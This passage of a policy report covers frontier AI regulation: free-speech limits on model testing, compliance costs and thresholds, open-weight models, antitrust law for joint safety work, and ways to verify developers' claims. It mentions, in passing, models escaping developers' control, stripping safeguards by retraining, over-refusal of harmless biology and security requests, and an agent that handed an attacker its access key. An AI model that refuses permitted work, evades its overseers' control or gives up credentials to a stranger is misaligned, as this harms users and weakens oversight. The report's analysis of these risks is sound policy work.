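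The right to receive information seems to be the best basis for protecting ordinary AI answers. A reader has much the same interest in a political argument whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that runs an automated attack has no comparable claim, because the target of the attack isn't trying to learn anything.

If courts do protect model outputs, a ban on releasing a model because of what it says will probably count as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. US courts presume such orders unconstitutional, and a leading standard allows them only when the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable. An American version of China's test would almost certainly fail in court. A test of hacking ability has a better chance, because the government can argue that it is regulating what a product does. The hardest cases involve models that explain how to do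 something dangerous. No court ruled on these questions when the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June.

### Limiting mandatory checks to severe harms

Requiring checks only for severe physical and security harms could reduce these conflicts. Such harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. The mandatory checks would not cover political bias or offensive content. FIRE similarly wants any new rules to be narrow and aimed at conduct, though it would first rely on existing laws.

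The limit would exclude most of the political tests described above. China could not fail a model for harming the national image, and the United States could not reject one for being "woke". CAISI could still test whether DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack, and universities or newspapers could study their politics.

The law would have to name the physical damage or technical act, such as disabling a power grid, because a limit to "security" would be too broad. China's list also includes "endangering national security", which officials can stretch to cover criticism. Manipulation is harder to classify, and the EU's code of practice already treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A tester could measure a model's persuasiveness by having it argue assigned positions on both sides, without judging which side is right.

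The limit would also leave out some serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging one teenager's suicide, because they don't threaten thousands of people. Developers would still face lawsuits and consumer-protection law, but usually only after someone has been hurt. A separate rule could require protections for children without giving officials general power over what models say.

Models would still refuse too many harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity, because severe harms are most likely in those fields. A regulator that punished developers only for answering dangerous requests would encourage them to refuse more. It should therefore test harmless requests as well, as China's standard does. A US regulator probably could not copy China's 5% limit on unnecessary refusals, since forcing a company to answer questions raises a separate free-speech problem. But it could require developers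 to publish how often their models refuse a standard set of ordinary biology and security tasks. This would be factual information about a product, and a laboratory could use it to choose a model.

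## Compliance costs and barriers to entry

Publishing refusal rates would cost a developer little, but a full outside audit could cost millions of dollars a year. Some small developers might give up or never start, which would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

If compliance cost every company $5 million a year for evaluators, lawyers and the staff who answer their questions, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance. The share would be 1% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. To recover the cost, the smallest company would have to raise its prices by 25% without losing any customers.

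There is no established rate for auditing frontier AI, but evaluators' budgets provide a rough check on the $5 million figure. Rasser's figures for CAISI, about 30 staff and $30 million since 2024, work out to roughly $400,000 per employee per year. At that rate, METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic cost about $210,000 in evaluators' time, and keeping METR's six-person team at the company for a year would cost $2.4 million. These sums exclude the company's own staff time and computing power. So $5 million is far too much for a light review, but plausible for a permanent team with deep access.

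Financial audits are cheaper. In 2025 Representative Ann Wagner, criticising the requirement for outside audits of financial controls, said they can cost a small listed company more than $1 million a year, Ho reported for Checkpoint News. Official figures from 2006 imply total audit fees of about $228,000 for a very small listed company with revenue of $20 million.

Revenue is also a poor measure for a start-up that relies on investors' money, and training spending is a better one. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and a company does one big training run a year.

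| Operations in the training run | Cost of the run | $5 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

These rough numbers leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they are consistent with a Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal, which put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of US firms building them at five to ten. The cost of computing power already keeps almost everyone else out, and an audit would add little to that barrier. Rules are much more likely to harm competition if they also cover companies well below the frontier.

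### Where to draw the line

Lawmakers usually try to spare small developers by setting a threshold. In October 2026 Sacks, the former White House AI czar, criticized a draft bill by Anthropic that treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He put the cutoff at about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By the estimates above, a training run at the cutoff would cost $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for a leading model.

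Regulators can easily check training computation against a developer's records and apply a computation threshold before a model goes on sale. But a developer can stop training just below the threshold. It can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model reason for longer when people use it, and a count of training operations may miss most of the resulting improvement. Small models are already good enough for a lot of work. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026), a software entrepreneur describes asking models to research his interests and build him a personal news site. This cost about a dollar with earlier models and about ten cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The example doesn't directly show how dangerous Luna is, but a low price or a small size is clearly no longer a sign that a model can't do much.

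A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over four years. If the price of computation also halves every two years, that run will cost about $3.5 million. Whether the law should still cover such a model depends on the risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist, so a fixed threshold makes sense for that risk, and lawmakers might even have to lower it. Speeding up AI research is a danger mainly at the frontier, so a threshold for that risk should rise with the frontier, and a single threshold can't suit both risks. A related problem, raised in Lawfare, is that the definitions of AI in state and federal bills may not fit future models.

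A revenue threshold protects small businesses more directly, and companies already keep the necessary accounts. However, it misses a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before selling anything, which a threshold based on research spending would catch. It can also discourage growth. With a $500 million threshold, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue gains $2 million in sales but, under the assumption above, takes on $5 million in costs, so it might put off growing or move some sales into a separate firm. Lawmakers can count affiliated firms together and phase the duties in, for example by requiring a cheap review at $100 million and a full audit at $1 billion.

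A threshold based on capability would address people's actual concern, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. A small developer may have to pay for the test just to learn that the law doesn't apply to it. The developer would also have a reason to understate the result, and benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness, as FrontierMath did.

A combination of spending or computation thresholds and testing would probably work best. Computation or research spending could serve as a cheap first screen. Models above the threshold would then take a short standard test, and only those that score high for dangerous abilities would need a full audit. Public funding for the short test would matter more to a start-up than exactly where the threshold is set.

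### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model cannot meet some duties, however much it spends. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot see what they ask it, update its safeguards or take it back. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the evening the government's letter arrived, but no company could do that with a model on thousands of other people's computers. A law requiring every developer to monitor use or be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open-weight models.

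A ban on open-weight models would remove an important check on the largest companies' prices. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different AI models, found that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on its service in August 2026 but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). Open-weight models therefore cost about an eighth as much per token as closed models, though customers may use closed models for harder tasks. Open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers, can also hold down prices for people who never use them (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15* of his newsletter).

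The security concern is just as real, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can only warn people. Testing before release therefore matters more than it does for a closed model. Evaluators should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and should themselves try retraining the model for harmful tasks.

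In other ways, open-weight models are cheaper to verify. Outsiders can examine them without the developer's permission, as researchers did when they caught models reciting benchmark questions. The released file also stays the same, whereas a closed model can change. Regulators could reasonably require strict testing before release and drop the duties that no open-weight developer can meet. A start-up with a model close to the frontier would still find this expensive, but it would be able to comply.

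Adapted models need their own rule. If a hospital spends $10,000 adapting one of Meta's models and the law counts the computation Meta used to train it, the hospital becomes a frontier developer. Counting only the computation the hospital adds avoids this. But removing a model's safeguards also takes little computation, so this exemption shouldn't cover people who remove them on purpose.

### Privacy law and financial audits

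No frontier AI law has been in force long enough to show its effect on competition, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and gave websites a reason to share less personal data with the outside companies that supply their advertising and visitor statistics. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the use of these suppliers by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

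Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely.

This mechanism could apply to AI even if the law exempts small developers. The small suppliers lost business because websites became more cautious about whom they worked with, and a bank that is accountable for its AI might likewise insist on a developer with a recognised audit. An exempt start-up would then lose the customer, even though it saved the cost of the audit. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, since a website can drop one of its many suppliers more easily than a bank can replace its AI developer.

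The GDPR seems to have harmed apps more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market with and without the law, they estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. However, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive.

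A University of Oxford (2022) response argued that the study probably overstated the exits, because it had no control group and left out a key variable. Without a comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect, the law's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that drove apps out of the store at about the same time. The app figures are also a poor guide to frontier AI, because the GDPR applied to hobbyists with free games as well as to large companies, whereas California's main AI duties start at $500 million in revenue. The figures are a better warning of what could happen if AI rules covered every business that adapts a model.

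US audit rules are a closer comparison, because they require an outside check and exempt some small companies from part of it. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2006 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported that smaller listed companies had faced disproportionately high audit costs. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces the agency's figures.

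| Company's market value | Audit fees per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
| $75–250 million | $0.56 |
| $250–500 million | $0.40 |
| $500–700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million–1 billion | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.13 |

The smallest companies paid about nine times as large a share of their revenue as the largest. That is a heavy burden, but the gap is much smaller than the 2,500-fold difference in the $5 million example because auditors charge more for bigger and more complicated companies. AI audits would probably also cost more at developers with more models and staff. The act did not cause all of the ninefold difference, since small companies pay relatively more for any audit.

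RAND researchers found that the higher costs of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had prompted more small companies to go private, Fox News reported. Congress later exempted smaller companies from some requirements, and GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found research suggesting that this had reduced their costs. It is less clear whether the exemptions were worthwhile. Whitehouse (2017) described a study suggesting that the exemption from outside audits of financial controls left investors no better off.

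Exempting small AI companies from verification is riskier than exempting small companies from financial audits. Bad accounts at a small company mostly hurt its own investors and creditors, who know that it is small, while a dangerous model could hurt people who have never heard of the company that made it. This is a reason to base exemptions on how weak a company's models are rather than on its size, and to help small companies with strong models pay for verification.

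### How a weak rule can reduce safety

One option is to regulate large companies and exempt small ones. Another, which some people prefer, is to regulate how businesses use AI rather than how developers build it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how this second approach can go wrong.

In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each can add some safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay an amount equal to the product's total safety. If the two companies split this revenue evenly, an extra unit of safety brings each of them half a unit of revenue, but it costs the company adding it twice the amount that company has already added. Each therefore stops at 0.25, and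 the product has a total safety of 0.50.

Now suppose a regulator forbids the specialist to sell any product with a safety level below 0.40, which the current product already exceeds. The developer knows that if it doesn't help, the specialist will have to reach 0.40 alone, and will do so because it would still make a small profit. The developer therefore adds nothing to the product's safety.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
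|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the weak rule, the product becomes less safe, the specialist loses most of its profit, and the developer gains slightly. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way.

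Under the rule in the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Either could have offered to do more voluntarily, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. The law makes the promise credible, which could be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The backfiring depends on customers being able to recognise safety and being willing to pay for it. If they can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, neither the developer nor the specialist has much reason to invest in safety without a rule, so even a weak rule would displace little voluntary safety work. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer omits, but a hospital software company can't do much about a base model that can give instructions for making a pathogen. Both points favour putting duties on the large developers,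 and the second suggests that a rule for specialists alone might do worse than the model predicts.

### Who benefits from the rules

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November 2026, gives an early outline of a federal law with requirements such as risk assessments and outside audits. Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

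Amodei had answered this kind of charge in August, in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. As examples, he pointed to the revenue exemption in California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and to Anthropic's preference for stricter tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power anyway, because the best models need so much computing power, and that good institutions can limit the companies that have it.

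Who is right depends mostly on the threshold. Under California's law, the smallest company with the full set of duties would spend about 1% of its revenue on a $5 million audit, which is unlikely to drive it out of the market. A threshold of 10^25 operations with no revenue exemption would be much harder on start-ups, and Sacks has a good point about a rule like that. His charge is less convincing as a claim about Amodei's motives. Anthropic could sincerely want a safety law and still draft one that suits itself, because its staff know their own costs far better than a start-up's.

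Safety advocates attacked the same October draft for the opposite reason. Some were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Regulatory capture can mean strict rules that keep rivals out or weak rules that barely constrain the big companies.

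Experts seem to worry more about weak rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, whose main concerns were that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes certain goals. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. These figures count the experts who noticed each channel and don't measure how much any channel changed a law. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), an article in the journal *AI & Society*, examines the problem in safety rules. Such rules seem especially vulnerable to industry influence because the companies hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people who understand the risks.

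In June 2026, OpenAI published a framework for governing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws, much more fully than it defined thresholds or ways of measuring risk. A company could benefit from such a law as soon as it passed, before anyone had worked out what the company had to do.

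If safety rules protected large companies from competition, those companies would probably welcome them, but many didn't. Amodei wrote that six months before his August post, most of the industry was still pushing to override all state regulation, with no federal approach to replace it. This was decent evidence that the companies saw the rules as a cost, but it has since weakened. On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI, and Microsoft's AI chief said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". They may be frightened by their own technology, may have worked out that they can afford the rules, or both.

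Leaving claims unchecked also favours big companies. Suppose a hospital thinks that a well-known developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million accident, and that an unknown developer's model has a 20% chance. It will want a discount of about $180,000 to choose the unknown developer's model, even if the two are equally safe. An audit that could convince the hospital they are equally safe would therefore be worth about $180,000 to the small developer. A $5 million audit would pay for itself with 28 such customers, and a $500,000 audit would need only three. An exempt company should therefore be able to choose a cheap, recognised audit.

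## Safety agreements among competing developers

Audits need a common standard to be cheap and recognised, and many of the people who could write a good standard work for competing developers. US antitrust (competition) law makes it risky for those developers to write standards together, and riskier still to agree to slow down development.

### What developers want to do together

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several kinds of cooperation. Companies can test each other's models, because each company's own tests miss some problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. Companies can also warn each other about accidents, agree on common standards so that outsiders can compare results, and pause together when a model turns out to be dangerous.

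In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies want a safety agreement because a company that slows down alone loses customers. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and releasing either model without three more months of testing has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the public $100 billion. Waiting would avoid $1 billion of expected harm per model. But a company that waits alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival, so neither waits. If both agree to wait, neither loses sales to the other and the public avoids $2 billion of expected harm, though customers get the new models three months later.

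The same agreement could be profitable even if both models were harmless, because the companies could spend less on research and keep selling their old models at full price for three more months. A court would need evidence about the danger to tell the two cases apart, and the companies hold most of that evidence.

Standards and shared test results can also harm competition. A standard might require something only the largest companies can do, and test results can reveal when a rival plans to release a model.

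### Limiting output and sharing information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that US courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they presume harm and don't consider any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but customers and rivals can also sue, usually for three times their losses.

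An agreement to delay models looks a lot like a restriction on output. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers come to pause.

| Version | Why the companies pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
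|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They have promised each other to pause | Considerable, because courts might treat it as illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
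| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | None |

The shared auditor matters most for verification. In an ordinary audit, the auditor tells a company about its own model's failure. If the auditor also tells a rival to stop work, one company's test result limits another's output. The rival also learns that its competitor's next model will be late, so it may feel less pressure to improve its own model or cut prices.

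Courts would probably judge most exchanges of safety information under the rule of reason, and Felstead expects most joint testing and incident sharing to be found lawful. The outcome depends largely on what the companies share. A description of a new jailbreak helps a rival fix its model, whereas a launch date or planned price helps it avoid competing. The American Action Forum points to the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, an information exchange for meat processors that allegedly spread sensitive information that let producers raise prices and cut output.

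Companies may also avoid lawful cooperation because they aren't sure it is lawful. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm comes from projects that never happen. It cites a Lawfare article suggesting that antitrust concerns may limit joint tests of unreleased models. But companies also have trade secrets to protect, so clearer law alone might not persuade them to show each other unreleased models.

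### Three Supreme Court cases

Three Supreme Court decisions on safety standards in other industries are useful guides for a body that certifies AI models.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned the society's ethics code, which forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true, because Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. An exception for dangerous products and services, the Court wrote, "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". The society could still adopt ethical rules that didn't suppress competition, and it could ask Congress to change the law.

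An AI certifier could therefore test whether a model helps people make weapons, and publish the result. The certifier would be in legal trouble if it refused to certify any company that released more than one model a year, on the theory that competition makes developers careless. Developers could reply that a badly tested model is a worse product, so delaying a release for testing benefits customers. This argument is better because it is about the quality of the product rather than the dangers of competition. But it is weaker when the main danger is to people who aren't customers, as with a biological weapon.

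*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay and won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, who was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the rule, helped draft a letter asking how the society interpreted the rule. The subcommittee's chairman, who had also worked on the letter, wrote the reply, which suggested that a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

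The Court held the society liable, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court thought liability would encourage such bodies to police their members.

A standards body for AI, such as the one Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed, would probably also depend on experts from the companies. Suppose a bank asks whether a start-up's new monitoring method meets the standard, and an engineer from a rival developer drafts the answer. If the answer is unjustifiably negative, the standards body could have to compensate the start-up. It should therefore ensure that every interpretation of the standard, including those in informal letters, is reviewed by someone without a competing product, and let the affected company respond before sending it out.

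Congress has since reduced this risk. Felstead notes that courts must now judge standards bodies' work on standards under the rule of reason, and that a body that notifies the government can limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. This limit doesn't protect companies that help write a standard and stand to benefit from it.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a company proposed that the National Fire Protection Association add plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires) to its electrical code. An expert panel approved the proposal, but steel conduit makers spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against it at the 1980 annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

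The steel companies had not broken the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, argued that because many governments adopt the code as law, influencing it was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Court refused to treat the association as a legislature, because it was private and its members had a financial interest in its standards. A company that uses its votes in such an association to exclude a competitor can be liable.

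A large AI developer could pack a vote even more easily, because it has thousands of technically qualified employees. It might have them vote to require developers to monitor every user, which no open-weight developer could do. A certifier could prevent this by giving each company one vote, reserving seats for customers, small developers and independent scientists, and requiring technical reasons for each decision. But developers can still legally lobby Congress for the same rule, even for selfish reasons. Antitrust law therefore offers some protection against capture of a private certifier but much less against capture of a regulator.

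### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

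The complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with it. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers object to "collective restraint", which they say lets companies avoid individual responsibility for safety, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

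The public statements alone seem a weak basis for the case. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing how much or when, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat tacit coordination as an illegal agreement. The subscribers may find more evidence in private messages. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that the three companies were working together on safety measures. The companies may have discussed only testing, but the subscribers have an obvious reason to ask what they discussed. No ruling in the case was public by early December.

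Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and used his essay to ask the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer at the firm V&E similarly argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman and Amodei may both be right, because companies can probably test each other's models under current law but can't agree to limit their progress without legal risk.

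AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Critics outside the government are also suspicious, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) describes the companies' request as "a ruse".

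### Four ways to make cooperation legal

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Most of the panel are former senior officials from the Justice Department and the FTC. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) printed seven answers. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies, and only one was open to an exemption. Another warned of industries' long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

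One expert on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2025) thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. The panel's answers don't represent the Chamber's position. They are also anonymous, so readers can't check whether an expert advises an AI company, though *The Prompt* says that panel members may decline to answer a question to avoid a conflict of interest.

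| Remedy | What it permits | How it could shelter a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Kinds of cooperation that officials say they don't normally challenge | Companies discuss launch dates and call it safety research |
| Advance review | One specific agreement that officials have examined | Companies describe a harmless plan, then go beyond it |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever the law lists, with protection from private lawsuits too | A delay continues after the danger has passed, and customers can't sue |
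| Government-run coordination | Limits that officials set and companies must follow | Leading companies persuade officials to set limits that hold back rivals |

Guidance is the easiest to issue. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and are working on new ones. The old guidelines included "safety zones", including one for collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticises the loss of these zones, but Felstead doubts that they would have helped frontier developers, because their combined share is too large. The Mercatus Center wants the new guidance to cover safety testing and standards. In comments that CEI quotes, Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, would exclude agreements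 on price, output, wages or customers, along with exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific agreement in advance. The department replies with a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this, and one stressed that the replies would have to be prompt. The department normally publishes the request with its answer, so outsiders could compare what companies promised with what they did. But neither guidance nor a letter stops private lawsuits. Subscribers could still have sued even if officials had granted Amodei's waiver in September.

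Congress could stop those lawsuits. Felstead favours an exemption for sharing information, modelled on one that Congress passed in 2015 for cybersecurity threats. A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce a frontier model risk. "Assistance" is dangerously loose, because a company could claim it was assisting a rival by delaying its own model. The institute also proposes letting the Justice Department and FTC seek court orders against anticompetitive conduct, but customers would have to rely on those agencies to act. Felstead would separately consider protecting development pauses that have a time limit and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

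*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the companies. But a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes might supervise them lightly, leaving customers in other states to bear most of the harm.

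Government-run coordination is the safest option legally, because companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. Limits on progress could still protect the leaders, depending on how officials design them. If every developer is allowed to improve its models by the same percentage each year, a company that is 20% behind will stay 20% behind. A common ceiling that developers can cross only after passing a safety test would let smaller companies catch up.

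Guidance and published review letters should be enough to let companies share test results and warnings, and Congress could add a narrow exemption if fear of private lawsuits still discouraged them. An agreement to slow development is different, because the companies would be deciding how much competition their customers get. A government should make that decision, and it would need its own evidence of the danger to decide well.

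## Checking claims without revealing secrets

Companies hold much of the evidence a government would need for such a decision, and they don't want their rivals to see it. Ideally, an outsider could confirm a developer's claim without obtaining the model's parameters (its weights) or training data, and without the developer obtaining the evaluator's private test questions. Five methods partly achieve this.

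| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Documents, records, interviews | The reviewers' conclusions | The reviewers, and the company to show them what matters |
| Secure remote access | Test questions | The model's answers | The company to connect the right model and not keep the questions |
| Trusted hardware | A private model, a private test and an agreed program | The result, and a signed statement of which program ran | The chip maker, and whoever has physical control of the chips |
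| Commitment | A model or a log | A short fingerprint | The company, for whether the log was true and complete |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's parameters and a prompt | An answer, and a proof that those parameters produced it | The people who wrote and checked the proof software |

### Letting people look

The oldest method is to give a few people access under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises. Companies already share secrets under strict terms with financial auditors and potential buyers. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic is probably the largest example at a frontier developer. Investigators can also come in after a single incident. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI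 and Hugging Face incident*. The main cost is staff, at roughly $2.4 million a year for a permanent team of six.

Reviewers can't forget what they have read, and some may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI could summarise material too sensitive for reviewers to see. Reviewers would then have to trust the summary, and a company that picked the model and wrote its instructions could bias the summary in its own favour. Letting reviewers read a few randomly chosen originals would make this riskier.

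With secure remote access, the model's parameters stay on the company's servers and the evaluator sends questions over a protected connection. The largest use so far is probably the four-company study that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes. Besides computing time, this method requires the evaluator to protect its access and whatever it learns.

The evaluator's questions are exposed too, since they pass through the company's computers. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that users have no evidence that the provider's software follows this policy. In November 2026, the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests that were supposed to leave no record. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention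 list.

### How evaluators protect what they learn

An evaluator with deep access to several companies is an attractive target, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as naming a company in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen.

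METR still had two near-misses in 2026, which it described in August (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app that AI had written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key and got it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing and produce strange error messages. There was also no spending limit, because a developer had given METR the credits for free.

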